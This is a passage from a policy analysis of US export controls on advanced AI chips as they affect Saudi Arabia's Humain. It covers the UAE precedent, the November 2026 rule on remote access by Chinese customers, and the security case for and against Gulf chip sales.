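Morgan Lewis expects the UAE rule to be the template if Washington extends similar treatment to other Gulf countries. Humain would gain little from a copy of the rule unless BIS also put it on the approved list, because a state-owned company could not qualify as a government agency. If BIS treated Humain like G42, Humain would have about nine months to become American in some sense, which would be difficult for a company that PIF and Aramco own entirely. Soliman thinks Humain is seeking outside investors to prepare for this arrangement.

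The difference already matters for Humain's sales. Amazon and xAI have announced plans to use its data centers, and both can now bring chips into the UAE without a license. In Saudi Arabia they would still have to apply for one or use Humain's allowance. Licensing takes time and its outcome is uncertain, so an American company that needs computing quickly has a reason to choose Abu Dhabi over Riyadh, even if Saudi electricity is cheaper.

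Some of the reasons BIS gave for the UAE's upgrade would be hard for Saudi Arabia to match soon. BIS cited the UAE's own system for controlling sensitive trade, its role in the recent American military operation against Iran and its investment of more than $1 trillion in the United States. BIS also has an export control officer stationed in the UAE. Saudi Arabia could strengthen its trade controls, but any decision to upgrade it will depend largely on its wider relations with Washington.

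### The November rule on Chinese customers

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not import Nvidia's best chips could often rent them in another country. BIS had said in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing power over the internet was not an export (Wiley, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, 2026). BIS described the new rule as bringing controls on remote access closer to those on shipping chips (*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026).

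The rule requires a license to send advanced chips to any data center in the world if the exporter knows that the site will provide "significant" computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in a D:5 country or Macau. Computing power counts as significant above 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it processes.

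That threshold is low for a company with Humain's ambitions. Perkins Coie equated 790 million units with roughly 50,000 high-end GPUs, so 12 million units equals about 760 GPUs. A GB300 counts for more units than those older chips, so Humain could rent out fewer than 11 racks, or less than 1.7 MW, before reaching the limit. Splitting a customer among several sites would not avoid the limit, because BIS adds up the computing power at data centers that share work over a network.

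Humain already needed licenses for its chips, so the rule mainly affects how its sites use them after they arrive. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule also applies when a data center changes how it uses its chips. If Humain imported chips for an American customer and later rented more than the threshold amount to a Chinese one, that change could require a new license. Data centers that were already providing this much computing to such companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a license to continue.

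None of the outside customers Humain has announced is Chinese, so the rule threatens no known deal. But if xAI or Together AI withdrew, Humain could not quickly replace it with a large Chinese AI developer. Infra could not freely offer the chips to Chinese tenants either if it took them over after a default. This matters to lenders who value a data center partly on how easily someone else could use it.

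Humain also has to find out who its customers are. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that BIS expects data centers to perform "robust due diligence on their customers", including on direct and indirect ownership. This will be harder when the customer resells computing, as Together AI does, because there may be several contracts between Humain and the eventual user.

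Countries other than China are also affected. Perkins Coie's account of the earlier rule listed Iraq, Lebanon, Libya, Sudan and Syria among the D:5 countries, and these are natural markets for a company that develops Arabic AI models. Most businesses there would stay far below the threshold, but a large national AI project might not.

The rule also introduced license requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. Humain's competitors in those countries have therefore lost an advantage over Saudi data centers. However, BIS exempted qualifying American companies there, so Amazon could probably still equip a site in Malaysia more easily than one in Saudi Arabia.

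### The security argument

Opponents of selling advanced chips to the Gulf worry first about diversion. Chips are small and valuable, and a buyer can resell them through intermediaries. Johnson cites reports that some chips from $12 billion of deals between Nvidia and the company Megaspeed may have gone to China. That case does not involve Humain, but it illustrates how hard it can be to track chips after a sale.

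A large data center is easier to police than a chain of resellers. Inspectors can visit a known site and count its racks, and Humain would risk its whole supply if thousands of GPUs disappeared. Remote access is a bigger problem, because a customer can use the chips without moving them. The November rule addresses this, but enforcement depends heavily on what data centers and exporters know about their customers. A Chinese company hiding behind a foreign subsidiary might escape notice.

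A separate concern is that American AI developers could come to rely on Saudi data centers. The Saudi government would then have some influence over them through its control of land, electricity and permits, and more of their computing would be within range of Iranian missiles. These risks matter little at 25 MW, since a developer could move the work elsewhere, but several gigawatts would be much harder to replace.

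A related worry is that chips sent abroad are not available in the United States. BIS evidently considered this objection, because it described the UAE's access as coming "without compromising U.S. digital infrastructure buildout". The 35,000 chips approved for Humain are too few to make much difference, but the objection would be stronger for 600,000.

The case for selling the chips is that Gulf governments will build AI data centers anyway, and the United States is better off if those centers use American technology. The Commerce Department said the 2025 approvals would promote "continued American AI dominance". The Middle East Institute describes them as part of a wider policy of "Compute Diplomacy", in which Washington uses access to computing to strengthen its alliances. The institute also considers the approvals a useful precedent for later deals.

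Selling chips also gives Washington influence. Humain needs new chips every few years, and each purchase lets BIS demand better security or cut off supply if the company has broken the rules. Refusing to sell would give up that influence and might send Saudi Arabia to Chinese suppliers. That risk depends on whether China can export enough good chips, which its companies are still trying to do. If they can't, Washington can insist on strict conditions without losing the customer.

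The Washington Institute's *Semiconductors, AI, and the Gulf* (2024) described a range of American options from permissive to restrictive, and current policy toward Humain lies somewhere in the middle. Approving chips in batches seems a sensible way to manage the risks, because BIS can check how Humain handles the first 35,000 before allowing more. But it is awkward for lenders, because Infra and any banks that join it may have to finance buildings and grid connections for hundreds of megawatts before Washington approves the chips for them.
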